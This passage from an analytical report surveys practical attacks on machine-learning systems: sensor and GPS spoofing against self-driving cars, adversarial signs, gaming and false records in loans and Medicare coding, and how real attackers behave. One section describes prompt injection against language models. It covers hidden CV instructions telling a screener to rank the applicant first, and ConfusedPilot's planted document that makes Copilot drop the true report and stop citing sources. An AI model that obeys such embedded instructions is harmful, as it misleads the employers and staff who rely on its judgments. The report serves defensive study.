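In a second experiment, Chuprov and colleagues tested one model, YOLOv8, under both kinds of attack. A computer sent 34 short driving videos to a server while an intruder on the same network flooded the server with traffic at three rates. In a separate run, the researchers added random noise to the videos before sending them. SNORT, a program that looks for signs of network attacks, inspected the traffic.

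| Condition | Average detections per video | Alerts per million packets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,219 | 13 |
| Flooding, 1.6% packet loss | 2,618 | 31 |
| Flooding, 3.28% packet loss | 1,281 | 32 |
| Flooding, 16.86% packet loss | 80 | 31 |
| Random noise | 750 | 4 |

Noise did more damage than the two lighter floods. It cut detections by 77%, although Chuprov and colleagues give the loss of performance as about 30% in the paper's text. They count noise as an adversarial attack, but adding it involves no calculation on a model, so it is a data-level attack by this report's definitions. Their only comparison on a single model is therefore between two crude attacks that require no knowledge of the model. The attacker needs access to the stored videos to add noise and a computer on the network to flood it.

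Flooding more than doubled the alert rate, while noise did not raise it. The rate without an attack is based on only two alerts, so the exact ratio means little. (The paper's alert percentages are a hundred times higher than its counts imply, so the table uses the counts.) The noisy videos were much harder to compress and took about 20 times as many packets to send, which an operator could notice without an intrusion detector.

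An attacker who causes packet loss also can't choose which errors result. Packet loss can make a detector miss signs in general, but it can't reliably make it read a particular stop sign as a speed limit sign or miss a single car. If the packets carry sequence numbers, as they did in this experiment, the receiver can detect that some are missing, so a well-designed system could stop relying on the images. Flooding is a threat mainly where images cross a shared network, as with roadside cameras that report to a control centre. It is less useful against a car whose cameras are wired directly to its computer.

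### Altered signs on commercial cars

An attacker can also change what the camera sees without access to the network or the car. The attacker computes an adversarial pattern on a substitute model, prints it and sticks it on a road sign. The pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the attacker includes many simulated views in the calculation. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition.

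Later tests suggest that such successes don't carry over well to other cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that hide signs in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025. They computed each attack on two substitute models and tested the results on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, giving 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute.

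In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer to other models. The original rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, and one of the two successes came from an attack with a rate of 18.9%.

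Wang and colleagues think that one reason is the way cars remember signs. Three of the four models needed to see a sign for only a second to remember it until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack must work throughout the approach, whereas a false sign needs to fool the car only once. If an attack works with probability $x$ in each of $m$ separate intervals, the chances of success are

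$$\text{hiding a sign: } x^m \qquad \text{showing a false sign: } 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and five intervals, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign but a 97% chance of making the car accept a false one. Wang and colleagues applied a similar formula to an attack designed with full knowledge of the model. The attack hid a stop sign in an average of 56.8% of camera frames, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the car's whole approach was 6.6%.

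Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that didn't remember signs also resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. The slow speed of the tests probably made hiding a sign harder. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, the speed limit on the car park roof where they tested. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, but less than four at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of working in each second would have a 10% chance of working for all 22 seconds and a 66% chance of working for four. The published attacks may therefore do somewhat better in ordinary traffic.

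The experiment that revealed the cars' memory was close to a crude attack. Wang and colleagues showed a parked car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past where the sign had been. The three car models with memory retained the sign in every run, whereas no calculated pattern worked on more than one model. However, people can easily see an ordinary sign in the wrong place, and the tests measured what the car displayed to its driver, not whether it braked.

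### False positions from satellite navigation

Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them. In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits imitation signals stronger than the real ones, and the receiver calculates a false position from them. This is a data-level attack, and it can be cheap. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites a simple spoofer that cost \$223.

Spoofing is common in practice, unlike adversarial road signs. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) analysed the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between November 2024 and February 2025. It found 31 areas where many ships repeatedly reported implausible movements, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. One was in the Red Sea, where spoofing began months before it caused the container ship MSC Antonia to run aground. The grounding happened in May 2025, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship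 Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a summary by a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS. Aircraft are also spoofed, and EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites an estimate of 41,000 affected flights in one month.

These cases show that attackers can falsify positions over wide areas, but they don't show what would happen to a self-driving car. Such a car usually combines GPS with motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and can locate the car by comparing its surroundings with a map. Many cars combine them with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to whichever source is less uncertain. In one dimension, if the car's current estimate of its position is $x$ with variance $P$, and a GPS reading $z$ has variance $R$, the new estimate is

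$$x + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(z-x)$$

The filter Shen and colleagues studied also checks for outliers. A standard check rejects the reading if $(z-x)^2/(P+R)$ exceeds 3.841.

Suppose $R$ is 0.09 square metres. When the car's position estimate is fairly certain, with $P = 0.01$, a false reading can be up to 62 centimetres from the estimate and still pass the check, but it moves the estimate by at most 6 centimetres. When the estimate is less certain, with $P = 0.09$, a false reading can be up to 83 centimetres away and move the estimate by up to 42 centimetres. After a few such readings, the filter may reject the correct position from lidar as an outlier and follow the spoofed readings.

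Shen and colleagues tested a filter that estimates the car's position in Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. They searched for the most damaging false signals at each point in a recorded drive. In 71% of cases, even these signals moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres, short of the 90 or more needed to push the car off the road. But some moved it by more than two metres because the filter happened to be uncertain at the time.

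They then designed an attack that first looks for such a moment and then rapidly increases the error. When the attacker had two minutes and used the best settings for each of six recorded drives, the error was large enough to send the car off the road at least 97% of the time and into the opposite lane at least 91.3% of the time. With settings chosen beforehand, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. Finding those settings took up to half a day.

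This attack requires more precision than broadcasting a false position to every ship in the area. The attacker has to follow the car closely, track its position accurately and know how the filter tends to respond, though not its internal parameters. The tests used recorded data, so no car actually left the road. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, are more cautious about real conditions, where noise and limited knowledge of the receiver often leave the spoofer with errors of about a metre.

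Even a small error in a car's estimate of its position can cause problems in other software that relies on the estimate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues shifted a simulated car's estimated position by less than a metre. In one case, the car's prediction model wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, although the car had detected that vehicle correctly.

### Phantom and missing obstacles

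Someone with a mirror can mislead lidar without knowing anything about the model. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes two ways. A mirror on a street corner can reflect the laser pulses back onto the car's own side, creating a false obstacle in the path of a turn. A mirror angled towards the sky or the ground can divert pulses away from a real barrier, so that it seems to disappear. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), researchers aimed radio interference from an antenna at a moving car's lidar and hid a chosen target, although the car was travelling at less than 10 km/h.

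A realistic phantom car needs many laser reflections over a wide area, which a spoofing device may be unable to produce. An attacker who can insert only a few false points can benefit from calculating where to place them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe adversarial attacks that make a detector report an object from only a few points. Faking an obstacle less than five metres from a modern lidar system remains difficult because a real object that close would produce a dense set of reflections. However, a phantom usually has to be close to make the car brake hard.

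Other sensors can contradict the false lidar data. For example, a camera may still show the barrier that the mirror hides from the lidar. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only four against a system that combined several sensors. Success rates for the other 55 are weak evidence of how a car with several sensors would respond.

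An attacker may get around the distance problem by exploiting the car's predictions. A phantom vehicle 20 metres away might not make the car brake, but if it appears to be moving into the car's path, the software may predict a collision and brake. The attacker has to keep the phantom moving consistently over many lidar scans. The method also depends on the software. Apollo may not predict the movement of an object that moves too slowly, so a parked car that appears to shift slightly might not have this effect.

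### From a fooled component to a changed action

*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) proposes a way to plan attacks on a whole vehicle. It represents the vehicle as a state machine, a list of driving states with rules for moving between them. The example vehicle has six states: stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing and parking. It uses different models in different states, such as a lane detector on the motorway and a kerb detector when parking.

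Suppose an attacker wants a car to stop and causes its camera to detect an obstacle that isn't there. If the car is designed to be cautious, it slows down and may then stop, but if it is designed to keep moving where possible, it changes lanes and drives around the false obstacle. The attack works equally well on the camera in both cases, but to stop the second car, the attacker might have to fake an obstacle across several lanes.

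Choi and colleagues look for an attack policy, which specifies the action the attacker should try to cause in each state. If the attacker can force a particular action with probability $\alpha$, and the car would otherwise take that action with probability $p$, then the chance that it happens is

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

With these probabilities for every state and action, the problem becomes a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. Reaching the target state earns a reward that shrinks with time, so the best policy balances the chance of success against speed.

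In an invented example, an attacker has two ways to stop a car that is keeping its lane. The car goes back to keeping its lane whenever an attempt fails, and it never slows down or parks without interference.

| Route | Chance of first step | Chance of then stopping | Chance of both | Average steps until it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decelerate, then stop | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 22.5 |
| Park, then stop | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 3.9 |

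An attacker who considered only the first step would make the car decelerate, because that works twice as often. But the route through parking stops the car almost six times as quickly. The best attack on the lane-keeping state therefore depends on how easy it is to fool models that the car isn't using yet. Choi and colleagues make the same point, although in one passage they write that the attacker prefers the state from which the car is harder to stop, which contradicts their equation.

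The framework applies equally to data-level and model-level attacks, since $\alpha$ could come from a mirror, a GPS spoofer or a calculated sticker. It is also work in progress, with worked scenarios but no field results. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the car's full state machine and the probability of success in every state. Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that those probabilities would be hard to estimate for a commercial car. The framework also assumes that an attack either causes the intended action or has no effect, but a real attack could cause a different action, such as a swerve when the attacker wanted the car to brake.

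## Gaming and false records in decisions about people

Loan applicants, doctors who file insurance claims and job seekers who send in CVs supply much of the data used to decide their cases. They don't have to break into equipment or a network to change it, as someone attacking a water plant's data would. Few of them know how the software works, but they have a fair idea of what a successful application or claim contains.

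### Improving, gaming and lying

An applicant who pays off a debt gets a higher credit score and also becomes more likely to repay the next loan. This is real improvement, so the lender has no reason to prevent it. Input gaming raises the score without changing what *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) calls the true qualification, here the ability to repay. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) describes how people may open or close credit cards or bank accounts just to improve their scores. Record falsification changes only the record. An applicant who forges a payslip has the same income as before, so the lender's data is wrong.

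*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) defines improvement as changing a feature that affects the outcome, and gaming as changing one that doesn't. Paying off a credit card can be either. Someone who pays it off for good has improved, but someone who pays it off the day before applying and borrows the money again a week later has gamed the score. A model that receives only the balance on the day of the application gives both people the same score.

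### The applicant's calculation

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that treats such decisions as a game. The decision-maker chooses a rule, and people then change their data if the benefit is worth the cost. In a form close to the one in *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a person with true features $x$ presents

$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\,\left[\,b\,f(z) - c(x,z)\,\right]$$

where $f(z)$ is 1 if the rule approves someone with features $z$ and 0 if it rejects them, $b$ is the value of approval to the person, and $c(x,z)$ is the cost of moving from $x$ to $z$. The decision-maker expects this and looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded.

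Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 600, and the people who will repay are those whose real score is at least 600. Approval is worth 2 units and each 20 points of gaming costs 1 unit, so nobody will raise their score by more than 40 points. People with real scores as low as 560 can therefore get approved, although someone at exactly 560 gains nothing by gaming. The table shows what happens if the lender raises the cutoff to 640.

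| Real score | Line at 600 | Line at 640 |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 570 | Approved, pays 1.5 | Rejected |
| 610 | Approved, pays nothing | Approved, pays 1.5 |
| 630 | Approved, pays nothing | Approved, pays 0.5 |
| 650 | Approved, pays nothing | Approved, pays nothing |

The higher cutoff keeps out the people who would not repay. But reliable borrowers with scores between 600 and 639 now have to game the system too, and those who refuse or don't know how don't get a loan.

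The higher line also works less well if gaming costs some people more than others. If an applicant at 570 can gain 20 points for half a unit, perhaps with an adviser's help, reaching 640 costs 1.75 units and is still worthwhile. If an applicant at 610 needs 2 units to gain 20 points, reaching 640 costs 3 units and isn't worthwhile. The lender then approves the applicant at 570, who is a bad risk, and rejects the one at 610, who is a good risk.

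A lender can keep its cutoff secret, but people will still try to reach it. Suppose the cutoff is 600 and everyone believes it is 620. An applicant at 570 gives up, because gaining 50 points would cost 2.5 units. An applicant at 590 pays 1.5 units when 0.5 would have been enough, and one at 610 pays 0.5 despite already qualifying. Secrecy stops some of the gaming here, but it also costs honest applicants money.

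The theory usually assumes that people know the rule exactly. If an applicant had a copy of a complex model and calculated the easiest change that would win approval, that would be much like making an adversarial example, which is a model-level attack. Most people rely instead on general advice about what lenders want, so ordinary gaming is a data-level attack, and probably a less efficient one.

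### When a bigger lie costs no more

Writing 650 on a form takes no more effort than writing 610, so the size of a lie doesn't affect its cost. What matters is the chance $p$ that the lender catches the lie and the total loss $L$ that follows, including the value of the loan. Lying pays if

$$pL < b$$

If approval is worth 2 units and the chance of detection is 10%, the total loss from being caught must exceed 20 units to deter a liar. If the chance is 50%, the loss must exceed 4 units. Raising the line to 640 burdens honest applicants near it but does not deter liars, because someone with a real score of 450 can claim 650 as easily as someone with a real score of 590. Larger lies may be easier to detect, in which case $p$ rises with the size of the lie and discourages the most extreme ones.

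Insiders can falsify records too. A hospital's billing staff, for example, can add a false diagnosis to a file long after the patient has gone home.

### Diagnosis codes in health insurance

Some of the largest measured sums come from Medicare Advantage, the part of US Medicare in which private insurers provide the cover. Medicare pays these insurers more for sicker patients. Certain recorded diagnoses raise a patient's risk score, which determines the payment. If a score of 1.0 were worth \$12,000 a year and heart failure added 0.3, recording heart failure would bring in an extra \$3,600.

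Extra diagnoses can be honest or dishonest. A doctor may record a real illness that others left out, an insurer may search old files for anything that raises the payment, or someone may add an illness the patient never had. Dowd (2025) notes in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* that Medicare allows additional diagnoses that make a patient's condition more expensive to treat, but that coding a condition the patient never had is fraud.

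MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), from the agency that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare because of more intensive coding. Medicare reduces all the scores by 5.9% to compensate, which leaves them about 4% too high ($1.10 \times 0.941 = 1.035$). The excess accounts for \$22 billion of the \$615 billion in total payments. MedPAC can't say how much of it comes from fraud and how much from fuller recording of diagnoses.

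Other evidence suggests that some of the extra diagnoses are for illnesses that no one is treating. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranked insurers' contracts by coding intensity, using 2019 claims from people who had switched from traditional Medicare. People in the contracts with the most intensive coding received relevant procedures and prescriptions less often. An untreated illness can still be real, so this doesn't prove that the diagnoses were false.

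Some cases go well beyond thorough recording. Affiliates of the health group Kaiser Permanente agreed in January 2026 to pay \$556 million to settle claims that Kaiser had pressed doctors to alter records after patients' visits between 2009 and 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Affiliates Agree to \$556 Million False Claims Settlement* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for \$556 Million* (2026) notes that Kaiser did not admit liability. The Villages Health, a Florida healthcare group, did admit to changing diagnosis codes and agreed to a \$541.5 million settlement. Central Florida Public Media's *The Villages Health's \$541 million settlement highlights the cost of 'upcoding'* (2026) reports that the group went back into patients' files months later to add diagnoses. Settlements are negotiated, so these sums don't show exactly how much the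 codes brought in.

A very simple learned model helped set these payments. Carlin, Feldman and Jung (2026), in *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data*, replicated Medicare's risk model with a linear regression fitted to past costs of care. Medicare publishes the weights, so any insurer could act as a white-box attacker. But adding a false diagnosis doesn't require exploiting an error in the model. A false heart-failure code would raise the payment under any model, however sophisticated, that correctly predicts higher costs for patients with heart failure.

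Medicare's attempts to limit the overpayments resemble raising the line in the loan example. Medicare finished phasing in a new risk model in 2026, and MedPAC credits this with reducing the effect of intensive coding from 14% in 2024 to a projected 10%. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, calculated that risk scores were 5.8% lower under the new model, with large differences between insurers.

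The flat 5.9% cut is less targeted. It penalises insurers who code modestly and leaves the most aggressive ones with most of their gains. In 2024, 16% of patients were in plans whose extra coding was less than the cut, so those plans lost more from the cut than they had gained from the coding. Eight insurers had coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare's.

### Billing codes or medical images

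Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built image classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. They fooled all three with calculated changes to the images, with and without full knowledge of the model. They argued that such an attack could be more useful to a fraudster than submitting another patient's image, because medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints and an insurer could check whose they are. A slightly altered image of the right patient would pass that check.

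Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that nobody had yet found sophisticated adversarial attacks in health care, but that doctors and hospitals had long shaped their billing codes to influence insurers. Insurers were increasingly using machine learning to look for fraudulent claims.

In one example from Finlayson and colleagues, the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It suggested billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the claim is true, but omitting the one for metabolic syndrome changes the decision. Finlayson and colleagues place this in a grey area between fraud and good practice, partly because it may help patients get care.

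*FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (Finlayson, 2019) explains the change of focus. Insurers were already using machine learning for the first decision on many claims, but no insurer or regulator was known to use image analysis to approve anything. Doctors usually got little explanation for a refusal and found acceptable codes largely by trial and error. Finlayson also expected many doctors to hesitate to submit a fake image but to be comfortable choosing the most favourable of several genuine ones.

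Later events support the choice of target better than the predicted method. Hospitals now use AI to choose billing codes. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans \$942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports an analysis by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, an insurers' group. The analysis attributes \$942 million in extra costs for similar care to these tools, because hospitals classified more stays as medically complex. The association's Razia Hashmi accepts that some of the difference may be correct coding, but she considers upcoding (coding a case as more serious or expensive than it was) more likely. Companies that make the tools blame the billing system instead, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). Both sides have a financial interest, and a comparison of similar hospitals can't show whether any particular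 code was false.

In these cases, the hospital uses a learned model to write the claim, while the payment for a hospital stay typically depends on fixed rules that assign the stay to a price category. Finlayson and colleagues had warned of software that would search for combinations of codes that maximise payment or get past an insurer's fraud detector. Such a search would be a model-level attack if it used the detector or a copy of it. A tool that finds more billable conditions in a patient's notes doesn't need any information about the detector.

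### Applications that a language model reads

Employers increasingly use language models to screen CVs, and such models can also read insurance claims or business reports. A language model receives its instructions and the document it judges as one piece of text, so a document can affect the decision without any change to the model's weights. The document might contain a false claim, such as a job the applicant never held, which the model treats as true. It might also contain an instruction to rank the applicant first, which the model may follow as if it came from the employer.

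Putting such text into a document to influence a language model is called prompt injection. A false claim can also mislead a human reader, but an instruction to the model would look suspicious, so applicants tend to hide such instructions in white or tiny type.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real CVs for text that software could extract but people could not see. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text was only material such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, with no instructions. Some applicants may have had the skills they listed in hidden text, which would make this gaming rather than falsification.

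Applicants were hiding text in CVs before employers used language models to screen them. Zhang and colleagues found hidden keywords in CVs from 2019, when applicants were probably trying to get past keyword searches and other conventional software. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share of CVs with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

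Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a lower bound because the detector may miss some cases. But their manual checks suggest that about 14% of its flags are wrong, so the true share could also be slightly lower. None of the hidden text seemed to come from a calculation on a model. The researchers did not test whether any of it improved an applicant's chances.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, ran a controlled test of how added text affects a CV's ranking. They had two language models rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job, then added one line to one CV. The line either praised the candidate or instructed the model to classify the candidate as superior to all the others, without mentioning any new qualification. In some tests, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In others, half had ten years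 and half had five. The table gives the average number of places the altered CV gained.

| CV with the added line | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| More experienced, mixed group | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Less experienced, mixed group | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

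Ten equal candidates start at an average place of 5.5, so their average gain can be at most 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, both lines produced gains close to that. The instruction had an even greater effect for the less experienced candidates in the mixed group. Five candidates out of ten can start no lower than eighth on average, so a gain of 6.5 places means they finished at 1.5 or better on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice their experience. Baxi and colleagues understate this result when they say that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones.

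GPT-4o-mini was much harder to influence, and praise had almost no effect on it. The figures may not apply to current systems that screen real applications, because both models are now well behind the best available and the invented CVs differed only in experience.

The advantage shrinks as more applicants use the same trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, it had almost disappeared once about 80% of CVs contained the line. Far fewer real applicants hide text. If 1% do, an applicant who does so in a group of ten has about a 91% chance of being the only one. But most real hidden text lists skills or experience, which Baxi and colleagues did not test, so their results don't show how much those applicants gain.

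### Planted reports inside a company

An employee can plant a document that later affects a colleague's decision. Many workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a company's files for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of attack on Microsoft's Copilot. In the paper's scenario, a saleswoman creates a report that falsely claims sales have fallen and saves it on a shared drive, hoping the company will close its operations in the region.

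Planting the false report alone did not work. When the sales director asked about sales, Copilot presented both the false report and the true one, with links to each, so the director would probably have noticed the contradiction. The attack worked after the researchers added a sentence claiming that the false report took priority over other documents, which led Copilot to leave out the true report. Another planted instruction stopped Copilot from citing its sources, which would make the false report harder to trace. A document could also continue to affect Copilot's answers after it was deleted.

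The attacker needed permission to save and share a file, but not to edit the true report or change the model. This is a data-level attack. The first attempt failed for much the same reason that a partial replay attack in a water plant fails, which is that true readings contradict the false ones. The added instruction fixed this by keeping the true report out of the answer.

An insurer that uses a language model to read repair invoices could receive an invoice containing hidden instructions to the model, or one for a repair that never happened. It might find the hidden instructions by comparing the text that the software extracts with what a person can see on the page. The invoice for the false repair may look ordinary, so someone would have to inspect the car to detect the fraud.

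## What attackers do in practice and what it costs them

Phishers, who copy a company's login page to steal passwords, and people who file false invoices often have to get past software they know little about. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers usually do this with simple tricks, while researchers concentrate on attacks that hardly anyone uses. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the papers, 63% tested images and only 20% experimented on real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues support their argument with three cases.

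### Spam, phishing pages and a competition

The first case is Facebook's system for stopping spam. Its four layers look for automated posting, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last layer. An earlier layer can therefore still stop a spammer who has a perfect adversarial image, and the spammer usually can't tell which layer did so.

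The second case is a security company's phishing detector, which compares images of web pages with those of real companies. In July 2022, it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to mislead the detector. Twenty-five of the 100 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it. Others left out the name or misspelled words such as "password". These are data-level attacks, and phishers have used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades.

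This sample probably misses the most successful attacks. A well-calculated adversarial example would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would not be among those it was uncertain about. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove how anyone made a page without asking the attacker.

The third case is a 2021 competition to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors but still looked the same. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but took until the last of the 42 days. A contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, probably with little human effort. The attack with the fewest queries may therefore have taken the most labour, although the winners spent some of the time waiting to see how their rivals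 did.

Contestants received the detectors' score for every page, but most phishers get less feedback than that. To test a page against the detector in the second case, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product and wait to see whether it blocked the page.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker can exploit a model without using gradients, by trying random changes and keeping whichever works best. The title of the 2022 paper therefore rules out fewer attacks on models than it seems to.

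Some of the authors worked at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, which helped them study systems that outsiders rarely see. But all three cases involve spam or phishing, where an attacker can make thousands of attempts and needs only a few to work. A saboteur in a water plant may get only one attempt, so has more reason to calculate it carefully.

### What access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI to find out how often attackers would have the access that researchers assume (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). The table gives the share of respondents who reported that outsiders had each kind of access.

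| Access for outsiders | Attack it would allow | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning | 6.6% |
| Training data and live inputs | Backdoor with a trigger | 4.7% |
| Model and live inputs | White-box adversarial examples | 4.1% |
| Live inputs, without needing the model | Black-box adversarial examples | 34.6% |

The first and last rows may overstate how much more often black-box attacks are possible than poisoning, because an attacker may be able to poison data before a company collects it. About 72% of respondents kept their training data closed to outsiders, and at least 42% of that group took some of the data from public sources. Those who used public sources make up about 30% of all respondents, and adding them to the 6.6% gives a total close to the figure for black-box attacks. This total is an upper estimate, because outsiders can't edit every public source.

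Researchers often assumed more access than attackers would have. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attack altered 10–30% of the training data, but at most about 11% of survey respondents got that share of their data from public sources. Most got either less or much more. In eight of 11 papers on black-box attacks, the attack needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. About 37% allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit.

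The survey doesn't show how many systems an attacker could reach. Respondents described only the access they knew about, 70 of them answered only part of the questionnaire, and most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. An engineer at a water plant might truthfully answer that outsiders have no access to the detector's inputs, even though someone could change those inputs by tampering with a sensor.

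### Whether a hardened model is worth its cost

Developers can harden a model by training it to resist adversarial examples, but hardened models usually make more mistakes on ordinary data. In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most deployed systems have no immediate need for one. They compare the cost of the extra mistakes with the savings from the attacks that hardening stops. If the cost of training is left out, the two are equal when

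$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

where $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost through hardening, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An error caused by an attack costs $c_a$, and an ordinary error costs $c_n$. If both cost the same, the equation simplifies to $z = Ap$. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases, hardening is worthwhile only if accuracy stays above 94.05%. Hardening can also require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for training.

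The best reply is that the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Raff and colleagues themselves point out that a lender can often recover money lent by mistake to an honest borrower, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. The table applies their equation to other costs and attack rates.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack error, compared with an ordinary one | Lowest accuracy at which hardening pays |
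|---|---|---|
| 1% | The same | 94.05% |
| 1% | 10 times | 86.3% |
| 0.001% | The same | 94.999% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 times | 94.06% |

Defending against attacks on one input in 100,000 can justify almost the same loss of accuracy as defending against attacks on one in 100, if each successful attack does a thousand times as much damage. That could be true of a water plant, where an ordinary error might lead to an unnecessary inspection and a successful attack might flood a building. Attackers may also strike more often once they learn that a model is easy to fool, so a low attack rate in the past is a poor basis for deciding how much accuracy to give up.

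The argument is also not evidence that adversarial examples are weak, because the equation assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. Raff and colleagues base their argument on how rarely attacks happen and how much hardening costs.

### From "rarely seen" to "ineffective"

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports, of which two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese said the researchers had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

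This count is rough because a news report may describe an attack without using either term. There was also no matching search for data-level attacks, so the count can't show which kind is more common. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeat that nobody has found real attackers using gradients. Both cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so they add no new cases.

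Real attacks on data are easier to find. Raff and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, Twitter users taught it to post racist messages. False readings hid Stuxnet's sabotage, false GPS signals have misled ships, and medical billing staff have added diagnoses to patients' files. But the accounts of Stuxnet and the ships don't involve a learned model, so they can't show that falsifying data works better than a calculated attack on such a model.

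For newer systems, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists AI agents, supply chains, prompt injection and weak access controls as targets or methods of attack on companies. Attackers can exploit any of these without computing a gradient.

The number of reported incidents also depends on how many people try an attack, how often it works, how often anyone notices, and how often the victim reports it. In this invented example, a third of the victims who notice an attack report it.

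| | Crude attacks | Calculated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 100 |
| Successes | 3,000 (30%) | 90 (90%) |
| Successes that someone notices | 1,500 (50%) | 9 (10%) |
| Reports | 500 | 3 |

There are 167 times as many reports of crude attacks as of calculated ones, but a calculated attack is three times as likely to work, so ranking the two by number of reports would put the less effective kind first.

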